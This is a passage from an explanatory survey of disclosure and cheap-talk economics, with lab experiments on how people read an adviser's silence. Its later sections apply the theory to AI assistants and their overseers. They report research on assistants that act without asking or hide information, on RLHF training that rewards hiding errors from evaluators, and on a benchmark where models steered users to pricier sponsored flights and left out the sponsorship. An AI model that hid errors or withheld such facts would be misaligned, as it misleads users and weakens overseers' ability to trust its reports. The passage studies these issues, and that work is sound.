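| No test | yes | 0.188 |
| 60% | yes | 0.182 |
| 65% | no | 0.228 |
| 75% | no | 0.188 |
| 80% | no | 0.160 |

Her own information leaves her worse off when it is accurate enough to stop the adviser from being honest but less accurate than the advice she loses. In this example, that happens when her test is right about 62% to 75% of the time.

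The same thing can happen when the adviser can't lie but disclosing his evidence lowers his payoff. Suppose his evidence is equally likely to put the chance that a project is good at 80% or 20%, and showing it lowers his payoff by 0.5. In the best equilibrium for the decision-maker, he shows the evidence when it puts the chance at 80%, and she takes silence to mean 20%. Her expected loss is 0.16.

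Now suppose she gets a free test that is right 75% of the time. If an adviser with good evidence stays silent, he expects the test to raise her belief from 20% to 31%. Showing his evidence would then gain him only 0.49, so he withholds it. She has to rely on the test alone, and her loss rises to 0.188. Kartik and colleagues note that a decision-maker in this position may prefer to commit to not seeking her own information.

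When lying is costly, by contrast, better outside information helps the decision maker. In the 2019 paper by Kartik and colleagues, an adviser expects this information to correct any false impression he creates, so he gains less by exaggerating. More advisers then reveal what they know, and they incur lower costs from exaggerating, so both sides are better off.

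## Do people judge silence as harshly as the theory assumes?

The theorems about verifiable disclosure assume that the decision-maker draws the right conclusion from silence. If she is too trusting, an adviser can gain by hiding bad news that he would otherwise have to admit. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratories, where they control what the adviser knows and can rule out other reasons for silence, such as the cost of a certificate.

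### A laboratory test of unravelling

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people, mostly undergraduates, play a game much like the one with the job applicant. They played 45 rounds in random pairs. In each round a computer drew a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to the adviser, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. The decision-maker then guessed the number. The decision-maker earned more the closer the guess was to the number, and the adviser earned more the higher the guess was. In theory, advisers should report every number above 1, and decision-makers should guess 1 after silence.

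The table compares two groups whose members switched roles at random. One group got no feedback. In the other, both players learned the true number and the guess after every round.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers reported a 1 | 11% | 11% |
| Advisers reported a 2 | 43% | 50% |
| Advisers reported a 3 | 78% | 85% |
| Advisers reported a 4 | 93% | 96% |
| Advisers reported a 5 | 93% | 95% |
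| Average number behind silence | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Unravelling started at the top, as the theory predicts, but stopped early. A decision-maker who ignored the adviser's motives would guess 3 after silence. Without feedback, the average guess was about 40% of the way from the right answer to 3. Advisers therefore gained by hiding a 2, and they seem to have known this. When Jin and colleagues asked them to estimate the average guess after silence, their answers averaged 2.14.

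Without feedback, decision-makers whose advisers stayed silent earned about 13% less than they would have with the best guess, and 26% less than under full disclosure. Even so, given how often these advisers reported each number, a decision-maker who believed every report and guessed 2.25 after silence would have cut her expected squared error by about 77% compared with having no advice.

### Why people trust silence too much

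Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people judge silence too leniently. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the stakes by ten for one final decision, decision-makers lost about the same share of their possible earnings as before. In the groups whose members switched roles, people usually hid the lowest numbers as advisers, but as decision-makers they still guessed too high after silence.

Their stated beliefs suggest that they went wrong by overestimating how often advisers stayed silent about middling numbers. Without feedback, people who had switched roles thought advisers reported a 2 only 28% of the time, when the true figure was 43%. They also underestimated how often advisers reported a 3.

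After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed both groups how often advisers had reported and hidden each number, but the players' guesses after silence got no lower in the five extra rounds that followed. Direct feedback did work, though slowly. In the last 15 rounds, the group with feedback guessed 1.50 on average after silence, when the right answer was 1.46. The group without feedback was still guessing 2.09, when the right answer was 1.67.

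A few people guessed wrongly even when the adviser had told them the number, so some of the error had nothing to do with silence. Jin and colleagues used these mistakes to estimate how much confusion and generosity could explain, and found that these two factors couldn't account for the guesses after silence. Adding naivety to the model made it fit much better, but their estimate of how naive people were is imprecise. Without feedback, the weight on fully naive beliefs could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, partly because people could guess only in steps of one half.

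The result also held when 84 other people played with numbers from 1 to 10. Their guesses after silence averaged 3.42, while the true numbers averaged 2.62. Earlier experiments, including one by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in 1989, came closer to full unravelling, but they had several buyers compete in an auction. Jin and colleagues point out that auction bidding can introduce its own biases.

Outside the laboratory, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied film studios that refuse to show a film to critics before it opens. Jin and colleagues report that the study found studios tend to do this with their worse films, and that audiences don't fully take this into account. Field evidence is harder to interpret, because a firm may stay silent for several reasons at once, but it fits the laboratory results.

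If feedback teaches people to distrust silence, they should learn faster about some things than others. Jin and colleagues contrast the crunch of a cereal, which buyers can judge by eating it, with the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen, which diners may never discover. People buy houses and cars too rarely to learn much from experience.

### Statements that are true but vague

An adviser who can't lie may do better with a vague but true claim than with silence. For example, a college ranked tenth can call itself a "top 10" college, which suggests a higher rank. This doesn't help if the decision-maker is fully rational, because she assumes that the college would have claimed a higher rank if it could.

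Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, tested vague statements with 158 people in Munich, who played 15 rounds with feedback after each. Advisers saw a whole number from 0 to 5. Half could only report it exactly or stay silent, while the other half could also report any range that contained it. In theory, an adviser who sees a 2 and can be vague should say "between 2 and 5". A sophisticated decision-maker takes this to mean 2, while a naive one picks the middle of the range, 3.5.

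Most advisers found this strategy. For every state except 1, their most common choice matched the theory's prediction. Advisers who could be vague said something 75% of the time, compared with 51.5% for those who had to be exact.

After silence or a vague statement, decision-makers fell into two distinct groups, those who guessed near the right answer and those who chose the middle of the possible range. Deversi and colleagues classed 57% of decision-makers as sophisticated, meaning they chose the exact middle less than 15% of the time. On average, people guessed too high under both rules. When advisers had to be exact, the average guess after silence was about 1.65, while the right answer was about 1.25.

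Banning vague statements should help naive decision-makers, who can take an exact report at face value, and slightly hurt sophisticated ones, who can decode a vague statement but not a silence. In the 2018 version of *Spin Doctors*, the ban reduced naive decision-makers' average error by 0.25. It reduced the average error across all decision-makers by only 0.06, which could easily be chance. When Deversi and colleagues kept only the 70% of rounds in which the adviser behaved as the theory predicts, the overall reduction rose to 0.16 and became statistically significant. They ran this test after seeing the full results, so it is weaker evidence than the effect on naive decision-makers.

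Some organisations already impose such a ban. The German product tester Stiftung Warentest gives each product both an exact mark and a broader grade such as "very good", and doesn't let firms advertise the grade without the mark.

### What naivety does to the value of the adviser's knowledge

The Dye model shows how much a naive decision-maker gains from a better informed adviser. As before, the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the adviser has exact evidence of it with probability q. Suppose the decision-maker believes whatever he shows her but assumes he has no evidence when he is silent, so she responds to silence with 0.5. He then discloses any state above 0.5 and hides any state below it.

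If he has no evidence, her expected loss is 1/12. If he has evidence and the state is above 0.5, she loses nothing. If he has evidence and the state is below 0.5, she still chooses 0.5, and her expected loss is again 1/12. Overall it is

(1 − q)/12 + q/24 = (2 − q)/24

| Chance that the adviser has evidence (q) | Naive decision-maker | Rational decision-maker | Honest adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
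| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| 0.75 | 0.052 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| 0.96 | 0.043 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0 | 0 |

The naive decision-maker still does better as q rises, so the favourable result holds here. But she gets only half of what an honest adviser would give her, even when the adviser is certain to have evidence. Her loss from naivety grows from 0.005 when q is 0.5 to 0.042 when q is 1 because, unlike a rational decision-maker, she doesn't become more suspicious of silence as q rises.

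More precise evidence also helps the decision maker. When q is 0.75, her expected loss is 0.060 if the adviser's test shows only whether the state is above 0.5, and 0.052 if it shows the exact state. In both cases she gains only from good news, because the adviser hides the rest.

Naive decision-makers also make things slightly worse for sophisticated ones. Deversi and colleagues show that when the adviser always knows the state and a share χ of decision-makers are naive, he hides every state below χ/(1 + χ). If 43% are naive, as in their experiment, he hides every state below 0.30. The expected loss is then 0.039 for naive decision-makers and 0.002 for sophisticated ones, who would lose nothing if everyone were sophisticated.

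Vague statements can make the adviser's knowledge worthless to a naive decision-maker. Suppose he can report any range that contains the state. When he knows the state is x, he says "between x and 1", and she chooses the midpoint, (1 + x)/2. She is off by (1 − x)/2, so her average squared error is 1/12, the same as with no advice. Her expected loss is therefore 1/12 for every value of q. She is much more accurate about the best states, but she overestimates the worst ones by just enough to cancel the gain.

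She can also end up worse off than with no adviser if he can choose which result to show. In the earlier example, a good project passes a test 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. Suppose approving a good project gains her 1, approving a bad one loses her 1.5, and rejecting either gives her 0. With no adviser, she rejects every project. If he runs one test, she approves after a pass and gains 0.1 on average. If he runs three and shows her only the best result, and she treats it as the only one, she loses 0.09 on average. A rational decision-maker would know that most bad projects pass at least one of three tests, so she would reject every project and get 0.

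### Hiding compared with lying

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) compares advisers who can only hide the truth and advisers who can also lie. In the experiment, a computer drew a ball from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The decision-maker won $2 if she guessed the ball's colour correctly, and the adviser won $2 whenever she guessed red. Under one rule, the adviser could name the true colour or say nothing. Under the other, he could send any message.

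The adviser first announces how he will report each colour. He then sees the ball and can secretly change that plan, but the change takes effect only some of the time. The experimenters varied the chance that the original announcement would bind him. When that chance is low, the game is close to verifiable disclosure or cheap talk, depending on whether the rules allow him to lie. When the announcement always binds, the game is Bayesian persuasion.

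Fréchette and colleagues recruited 384 students at New York University, who played 25 rounds with full feedback. The table shows the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess in the last 15 rounds, taken from their 2017 analysis. A correlation of 1 means the decision-maker always learns the colour, and 0 means she learns nothing.

| Chance that the announcement binds | Hiding only, theory | Hiding only, observed | Lying allowed, theory | Lying allowed, observed |
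|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

In the first row, the advisers who could only withhold information revealed a little less than they should have. A perfectly rational decision-maker who heard their messages would have reached a correlation of 0.89. The actual decision-makers misread the messages, which lowered the correlation further, to 0.80. Advisers and decision-makers contributed about equally to the shortfall.

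The last row is more surprising, because the rule against lying should make no difference there. An adviser who can bind himself and can't lie should stay silent about every red ball and about half of the blue ones. Silence would then mean an even chance of red, and the decision-maker would guess red. About half of the observed choices roughly followed this pattern. In another third of choices, advisers announced red balls and kept quiet about most blue ones, as if they couldn't bind themselves. Fréchette and colleagues call this "commitment blindness". It led advisers who couldn't lie to reveal much more than they needed to, and the correlation was three times as high as when lying was possible.

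Advisers did respond to the chance to change their minds. When the announcement had an 80% chance of binding, those who could lie announced fairly informative rules, which would have given a rational decision-maker a correlation of 0.43. The messages they switched to after seeing the ball would have given her only 0.02. Among those who could only hide information, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.99, because an adviser who has seen a red ball wants to prove it.

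### Too much honesty and too much trust

In other cheap-talk experiments, people have been more honest than the theory predicts. Fréchette and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Cai and Wang, who varied how closely the two sides' interests matched. Advisers revealed more than they would in equilibrium, and decision-makers trusted them more than they should have.

Honesty reduces the harm that an adviser's extra knowledge can do. In the A/B/C example, the fine adviser gives the decision-maker 0.1 under cheap talk because he claims A when the state is B. If half of such advisers told the truth in B, she would get 0.25 on average. She would still prefer the coarse adviser, who gives her 0.4, but by a smaller margin.

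Trust can reverse the ranking of two advisers. Suppose that, in Crawford and Sobel's model with a bias of 0.2, the decision-maker chooses whatever number the adviser names. The table compares her expected loss with the rational decision-maker's from earlier.

| What the adviser knows | Trusting decision-maker | Rational decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| Only whether it is above 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.021 |

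An adviser who knows the exact state names a number 0.2 above it, or 1 if that would exceed 1. The trusting decision-maker in effect lets him decide, so her choice is slightly too high almost every time, but it draws on everything he knows. She even does better with him than a rational decision-maker would, because he has no reason to be vague with someone who never corrects for his bias.

This works only because his bias is small. If he always wanted the highest possible number, he would name 1 every time. If she believed him, her expected loss would be 0.333, four times the 0.083 that a rational decision-maker would expect to lose by ignoring him.

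### Experiments that vary what the adviser knows

Most of these experiments changed the rules or the feedback and kept the adviser fully informed. Few have varied how much the adviser knows, although that would directly test whether a better informed adviser leads to better decisions.

Two of the earlier auction experiments, by King and Wallin in 1991 and by Dickhaut and colleagues in 2003, included sellers who might not know the quality of what they were selling, as in the Dye model. The 2003 experiment also included sellers who knew only part of the truth. But the buyers were bidding against one another, so their prices don't show how well someone deciding alone would interpret a seller's silence.

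Degan, Li and Xie (2023) come closer to the question in *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*. In their experiment, an adviser tries to get a project approved by providing evidence of its value. They compare advisers who can use private information to choose what to disclose with advisers who don't have that information. Decision-makers face either a person or a computer, which helps separate errors in reading the evidence from uncertainty about how another person will behave.

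An adviser can also know more by having a larger pool of evidence to pick from. Ispano, in *Selective disclosure*, distinguishes how many pieces of evidence the adviser sees from how many he can show, and considers decision-makers who assume they are seeing all the evidence. Participants playing the adviser were selective but not ruthless, and held back some evidence that would have helped them. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, designed an experiment to measure the effects of picking from a larger pool separately from those of concealment. Participants' behaviour followed the model's main qualitative predictions.

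In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, advisers disclosed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes rather than one, because they expected that revealing only one of the two would make the decision-maker suspicious about the other. Decision-makers didn't become more suspicious, but they benefited because advisers expected them to. Advisers who discovered their mistake would have less reason to keep disclosing bad news.

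## Do the theory's assumptions hold for AI assistants and their human overseers?

Economists usually study advisers whose interests differ from the decision-maker's. Researchers who model AI assistants often assume instead that the assistant and its human overseer have identical payoffs but observe different things. Even then, the assistant's best strategy may be to act without asking the overseer or to hide information from her, and she may be worse off when she misinterprets its actions.

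### Acting without asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models an assistant that can take an action, shut itself down, or wait and let a human decide. The human knows whether the action would be good for her, but the assistant doesn't. If she is rational, the assistant always does at least as well by waiting as by acting or shutting itself down.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the assistant knows. In one of their examples, an assistant has code for deleting files from its overseer's computer. The overseer knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which type of code it has. The assistant can run the code, discard it, or ask her permission, but they can't otherwise communicate. The six combinations of version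 and code type are equally likely. The table shows what each side gets if the code runs, and both get 0 if it doesn't.

| Operating system | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. She allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it on the other two, where it would lose 0.75 on average. The assistant does best by always asking, and their average payoff is 1.

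Now suppose she can see the full number. The best plan is for the assistant to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which she allows on versions 1.1 and 2.0. Their average payoff rises to 1.33, but she now makes only half the decisions. If the assistant still asked every time, she would have to stop all code on version 1.0, because she couldn't tell the harmless type from the disastrous one, and the average would be 1.17.

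Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less often. In another example, an assistant offers to fix bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert, and the fixes are riskier if the code is an expert's. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it does best to ask unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it does best to go ahead in both cases. It then asks one time in three instead of two in three, and the average payoff falls from 1.83 to 1.67.

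In these games, giving either side more information never lowers the average payoff if both sides follow the best pair of strategies. But it can make the human decide less often. Garber and colleagues point out that this may matter because a model's payoffs can leave out some of what she cares about.

Better communication doesn't reliably restore the human overseer's control either. In one example, an assistant that can't communicate does best by always waiting for her to decide. With two possible messages, the best plan can be for it to wait almost never. With three, it can report everything it sees and leave every decision to her.

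### Hiding information to help

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever hide information from her. They define an action as interfering with her observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world but given her more informative observations, in Blackwell's sense.

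In one case, a user lists the versions of a software package she could install. Suppose there are four, only one works with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. If she chooses from all four, she has a one in four chance of picking the right version. If the assistant removes the three that don't work, she always picks the right one.

Removing items at random would be a garbling of the list, but this assistant chooses what to remove based on what it knows. If the human understands how it chooses, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's strategy as a whole doesn't garble the human's information, even when some of its individual actions do.

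The incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information, or if it can freely send the human everything it knows. In the second case, it could show her the full list and tell her which version works. In practice, reading takes time and she may misunderstand, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to persist even when assistants can write to their users.

An assistant may also hide information to learn what the user wants. For example, a user may be choosing between two computers of the same kind, when the assistant will later have to choose between that kind and another for her. By making one of the computers look like the other kind, the assistant can learn from her choice which kind she prefers. It doesn't need to do this if both sides can communicate freely.

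The third incentive comes from human error, and it can arise even when neither side has private information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings, where the worse one is worth 0 and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual lists the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. With one plausible error rate, a user gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because she makes more mistakes when she learns from the manual that the better setting is worth only 1.

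They also simulated a person choosing among five products. When the assistant knew nothing that she didn't, hiding products only lowered their payoff. As the assistant learned more, hiding more products became worthwhile.

### A warning that the overseer doesn't understand

These results assume that the human understands the assistant's strategy. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use limited human oversight. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) extends that work to cases where each side has private information.

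In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf. The shelf has a 30% chance of being damaged, and the robot can detect damage but its operator can't. Taking the item is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, so she gains 49 on average. Asking her to review the plan carries a penalty of 100.

If she sees a request as routine, she will let the robot go ahead, because an average payoff of 49 is better than nothing. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and sometimes it knowingly brings the shelf down. She gets 49 on average, the same as if it had no sensors. If she understood that it asks only when the shelf is damaged, she would stop it, and her average payoff would rise to 271.

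The robot and the operator have the same payoffs, so the loss comes entirely from the operator's failure to interpret a request as a warning. Tong shows that repeated interaction can help, either because the operator learns from the results or because she learns what a request means.

Other people may also respond to the assistant's knowledge. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers an assistant that shares a defender's goals in a contest with an attacker. The defender may do worse when the assistant is informed, because the attacker anticipates the assistant's advice. Similarly, the firm in the first section earned less because its rival knew that the firm could see the rival's output.

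### Training on feedback from people who see only part

Developers often train assistants with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare examples of the assistant's behaviour and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where those people can't see everything the assistant did. Training then favours whatever looks best to them.

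For example, suppose an assistant tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error message is worth −5, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −10, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. Not trying is worth 0. The evaluator sees only a log, which is empty if the assistant didn't try or if it hid an error. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log is due to a hidden error, she gives it an expected value of −2.

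The overseer therefore rates a silent failure above an open one, so training favours an assistant that hides its errors. She thinks this assistant is worth 4 on average, but it is actually worth 0, less than the 2.5 that an open assistant would be worth. She would rate the open assistant higher only if she put the chance of a hidden error above 50%.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem, *overjustification*. If she takes an empty log to mean that the assistant did nothing, when the installation actually went smoothly, training favours long logs that show the work was done, even if she would rather not read them. Lang and colleagues prove that if training picks a strategy that isn't truly best and rejects those that are, the chosen strategy must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the state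 fully determines what the evaluator sees.

The behaviour would look only as good as it is if the evaluator knew the assistant's exact strategy and applied Bayes' rule perfectly. In the example, she would then know that an empty log meant a hidden error. Training could also correct for her mistakes. When Lang and colleagues built a simulated evaluator's beliefs into the training, it produced the best behaviour in three cases out of four. In the fourth, her ratings didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages.

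*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach. It describes a case in which evaluators thought a robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If developers know what the evaluators believed, they can treat the evaluators' approval as a sign that grasping is good and train the robot to grasp. *RLHS* (2025) instead proposes asking people for feedback after they have experienced the outcome. An evaluator who had tried to use the software would know that it was missing, but might not know whether the assistant had hidden an error.

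### Can the overseer check what the assistant shows her?

Lichtig and Weksler's guarantee that better evidence helps applies only if the adviser can't fake the evidence. AI assistants produce some evidence that people can check, such as code they can run. Other claims are much harder to check. Emmons and colleagues note that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search the web and return only a summary. A reader can open any page the summary cites, but she can't see what the assistant read and left out. In Tong's software example, a chief executive without technical training can't inspect the code an assistant is changing.

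When a human overseer can't check the assistant's claims, the cheap-talk results apply, and a better informed assistant may be less useful to her. But if the assistant shares her goals or has transparent motives, better information does no harm in the best equilibrium.

In Lang and colleagues' model, the assistant can't write the log itself, so their results on hidden errors don't depend on false reports. They give the example of an assistant that manages someone's savings and reports gains that don't exist, but they exclude false reporting from their analysis.

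### Does she know what the assistant knows?

To interpret an assistant's silence correctly, an overseer needs to know how likely the assistant is to have found something. People may find this hard to judge. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. This shows that people's feedback depends on beliefs that may be wrong, although the study was about the agent's abilities rather than its private information.

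In the Dye model, extra evidence helps even if the overseer doesn't know about it. Suppose an assistant's chance of having evidence rises from 50% to 96%, but the overseer still assumes it is 50%. Her expected loss falls from 0.057 to 0.026. It would instead fall to 0.009 if she knew about the change and became more suspicious of silence.

The same ignorance can be harmful under cheap talk, as it was when the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model secretly learned the exact state.

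### Does she know which way it leans?

The guarantee for disclosure also assumes that the adviser always wants a higher action and that the decision-maker knows this. An overseer may not know what an assistant's training has favoured. Emmons and colleagues warn that assistants may hide information for a mix of good and bad reasons, so the overseer can't infer the motive from an omission.

Suppose the assistant in the Dye model is equally likely to favour a high number or a low one. An assistant that favours a high number hides evidence of low states, and one that favours a low number hides evidence of high states. The overseer therefore can't infer from silence whether the state is high or low, and responds with 0.5.

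| Chance that the assistant has evidence | Expected loss if she knows which way it leans | Expected loss if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| 0.75 | 0.037 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.042 |

The overseer still gains when the assistant has more evidence, but unravelling fails even when she is certain that the assistant has the facts. Although she reasons perfectly, she loses as much as the naive decision-maker in the previous section.

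An AI assistant's leanings may also change when developers retrain it. Emmons and colleagues show that a human can still form accurate beliefs about the world if she knows the assistant's original strategy and the rule that training uses to update it, but few users could know either.

### Can she read everything it shows her?

Emmons and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could process about 100,000 lines of code at once. No overseer can read that much before each decision, so the assistant has to select what to show her. The results for advisers who can show everything therefore no longer apply.

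What happens instead depends on the assistant's goals. The table compares an assistant that always favours approval with one that shares the overseer's goal, using the earlier example of a project whose adviser can show only one test result. The second assistant shows a pass only when its results taken together justify approval, and the overseer knows this.

| Tests the assistant runs | Overseer is right if it always favours approval | Overseer is right if it shares her goal |
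|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 66% | 74% |
| 3 | 60% | 77% |

As before, an overseer who doubts the assistant's goals can limit the damage by deciding in advance which result she wants to see.

### Do the two sides find an equilibrium?

The best strategies for an assistant and its overseer can be very hard to find. Garber and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any pair of strategies reaches a given payoff in their game is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

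Training may not find them either. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tested a standard training method on a simulated building task, and the resulting assistant didn't help the simulated human at all. The paper then used a method that plans ahead, adapted from a game-playing program. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient ways to learn nearly optimal strategies in one version of the problem, but both the human and the assistant have to follow an algorithm.

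The theory also assumes that the human knows a lot. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human's best strategy generally depends on what the robot currently believes about her goal, so she has to keep track of its beliefs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for a human who makes mistakes, but assumes that both sides know all the parameters of the game.

Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a human who ignores what the assistant's behaviour implies. If the assistant shares her payoffs and responds to her as well as it can, making it better informed never lowers their expected payoff. The assistant can treat her behaviour as another fact about the world, so it faces the same problem as someone deciding alone, and Blackwell's theorem applies.

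But making such a human better informed can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the human sees the row, the assistant sees the column, and all six cases are equally likely.

| Human sees | Assistant sees A | Assistant sees B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell only whether she is in row 3, she allows the action in rows 1 and 2, where it gains 0.25 on average. The assistant asks her when it sees A and shuts itself down when it sees B, and their average payoff is 0.5. If she can tell all three rows apart, she stops the action in row 2 because it looks bad on average there. They then miss a gain of 2 from an action the assistant would have let through, and their average payoff falls to 0.33.

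### Can training commit the assistant to a rule?

A developer might try to commit its assistant to a rule such as "report every error". As in Bayesian persuasion, this works only if the assistant follows the rule and the overseer has reason to believe it does. The failed assistant in *AssistanceZero* shows that training may not produce the behaviour developers intend.

Feedback deters only what evaluators notice, so it works more like the fines discussed earlier than like a commitment. If evaluators can't see the errors an assistant hides, they will reward it for appearing to report everything. *RLHS* proposes asking for feedback after the outcome is known, which would let them catch more of what the assistant left out.

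If the commitment fails, the results for disclosure still apply to whatever the overseer can check, and the results for cheap talk apply to the rest. Even a perfect commitment would not guarantee that a better informed assistant helped her. If a developer chose its assistant's rule to increase sales, users could end up worse off, as the decision-maker did with the fully informed adviser in the A/B/C example. A developer that chose the rule for users' benefit would have the assistant tell them the exact state.

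### Strategy or by-product?

An assistant may leave things out without intending to mislead anyone. Some people argue that strategic models still describe it well, because training selects whatever scores highest. Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require intent. In their simulations of hidden errors, the trained assistant switched from hiding to openness exactly where the theory predicted. In another example, training favours hiding bad luck and accepting a loss to reveal good luck, so the assistant acts much like an adviser who discloses only good news.

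The opposing view is that most omissions are by-products of imperfect training. For example, an assistant might drop a warning because evaluators liked short answers, whatever the warning said. Lang and colleagues used very simple tasks and simulated evaluators. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not cover a learning method that fails to find the best strategy.

If omissions are strategic, they should depend on whether the missing facts are unfavourable and become rarer when overseers grow more suspicious. If they are by-products, they may have little to do with what the missing facts are. Even an assistant that learned to hide bad news may not react to one overseer's suspicion until developers retrain it, unless it can work out during the conversation what she believes.

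The best way to interpret silence also depends on which view is right. The table gives the overseer's expected loss for two versions of the assistant in the Dye model. The first has evidence 75% of the time and hides bad news. The second always has evidence but fails to mention it a quarter of the time, at random.

| Assistant's behaviour | She reads silence as bad news | She reads silence as no news |
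|---|---|---|
| Hides bad news | 0.037 | 0.052 |
| Leaves things out at random | 0.028 | 0.021 |

The overseer loses 0.015 by trusting an assistant that hides bad news, about twice what she loses by suspecting one that is forgetful. If these were her only two options, she should read silence as bad news unless she thought omissions were more than about 68% likely to be random.

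## Do people decide better with AI assistants that know more but may leave things out?

A direct test would have to vary what the assistant knows and whether it may withhold facts, then measure how well people decide. Researchers have so far studied these things separately, and much of the work on what assistants leave out involves no human decision-makers.

### Do assistants leave out facts that matter?

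Counting omissions requires deciding when silence is misleading. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use software tools, silence counts as concealment only if the assistant knew an important fact and leaving it out would reasonably give the user a false picture. An assistant that imports eight files out of ten has hidden nothing if it reports that two failed, but has made a false statement if it claims to have imported all ten. Researchers can apply this test because they have records of what the assistant did. Users usually don't, so like the decision-maker in the Dye model, they can't tell an adviser with nothing to show from one that is hiding bad news.

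Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a study of advertising, *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. The researchers asked each model to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission, but left the decision to the model. In the first experiment, each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an otherwise similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

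In the second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. Most models often brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. When they did, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and the price 21% of the time. The table gives the results for five of the models, averaged over richer and poorer users.

| Model | Recommends the dearer sponsored flight | Leaves out the sponsorship | Leaves out the price |
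|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0% |

Claude 4.5 Opus favoured the company less often than any other model, but it was also the most likely to leave out the sponsorship. So a model can make few biased recommendations and still not disclose everything.

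Wu and colleagues found no false statements by the models about the cost, length or stopovers of any flight. The models could have lied, but they behaved like advisers under verifiable disclosure, who can withhold facts but not invent them. Another language model checked the statements and may have missed some false ones.

A missing price is easier to interpret than a missing mention of sponsorship. Every flight has a price, so a user who hears of a flight without one knows that the assistant left it out, and she can suspect the worst. Unravelling depends on her knowing this. But most flights have no sponsor, so silence about sponsorship could just mean there is no sponsor. Suppose half of an assistant's suggestions are sponsored and it discloses this 35% of the time, the average in the experiment. When it doesn't mention a sponsor, the user should still put the chance that there is one at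 39%. If it discloses sponsorship only 2% of the time, she should put the chance at 49%, so she learns almost nothing from its silence.

Instructions to put the customer first worked for most of the models, but not all. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended sponsored flights more often after nearly every change to their instructions, and often recommended them more than 90% of the time even when told to act only for the customer. Requests from the user may work better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on 12 models, most of which were not in the original test, and tried four requests that a user could add. The most effective, asking for a table, cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. Such a request fixes in advance what the assistant has to show, much like the rules limiting an adviser's discretion that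 Fishman and Hagerty studied.

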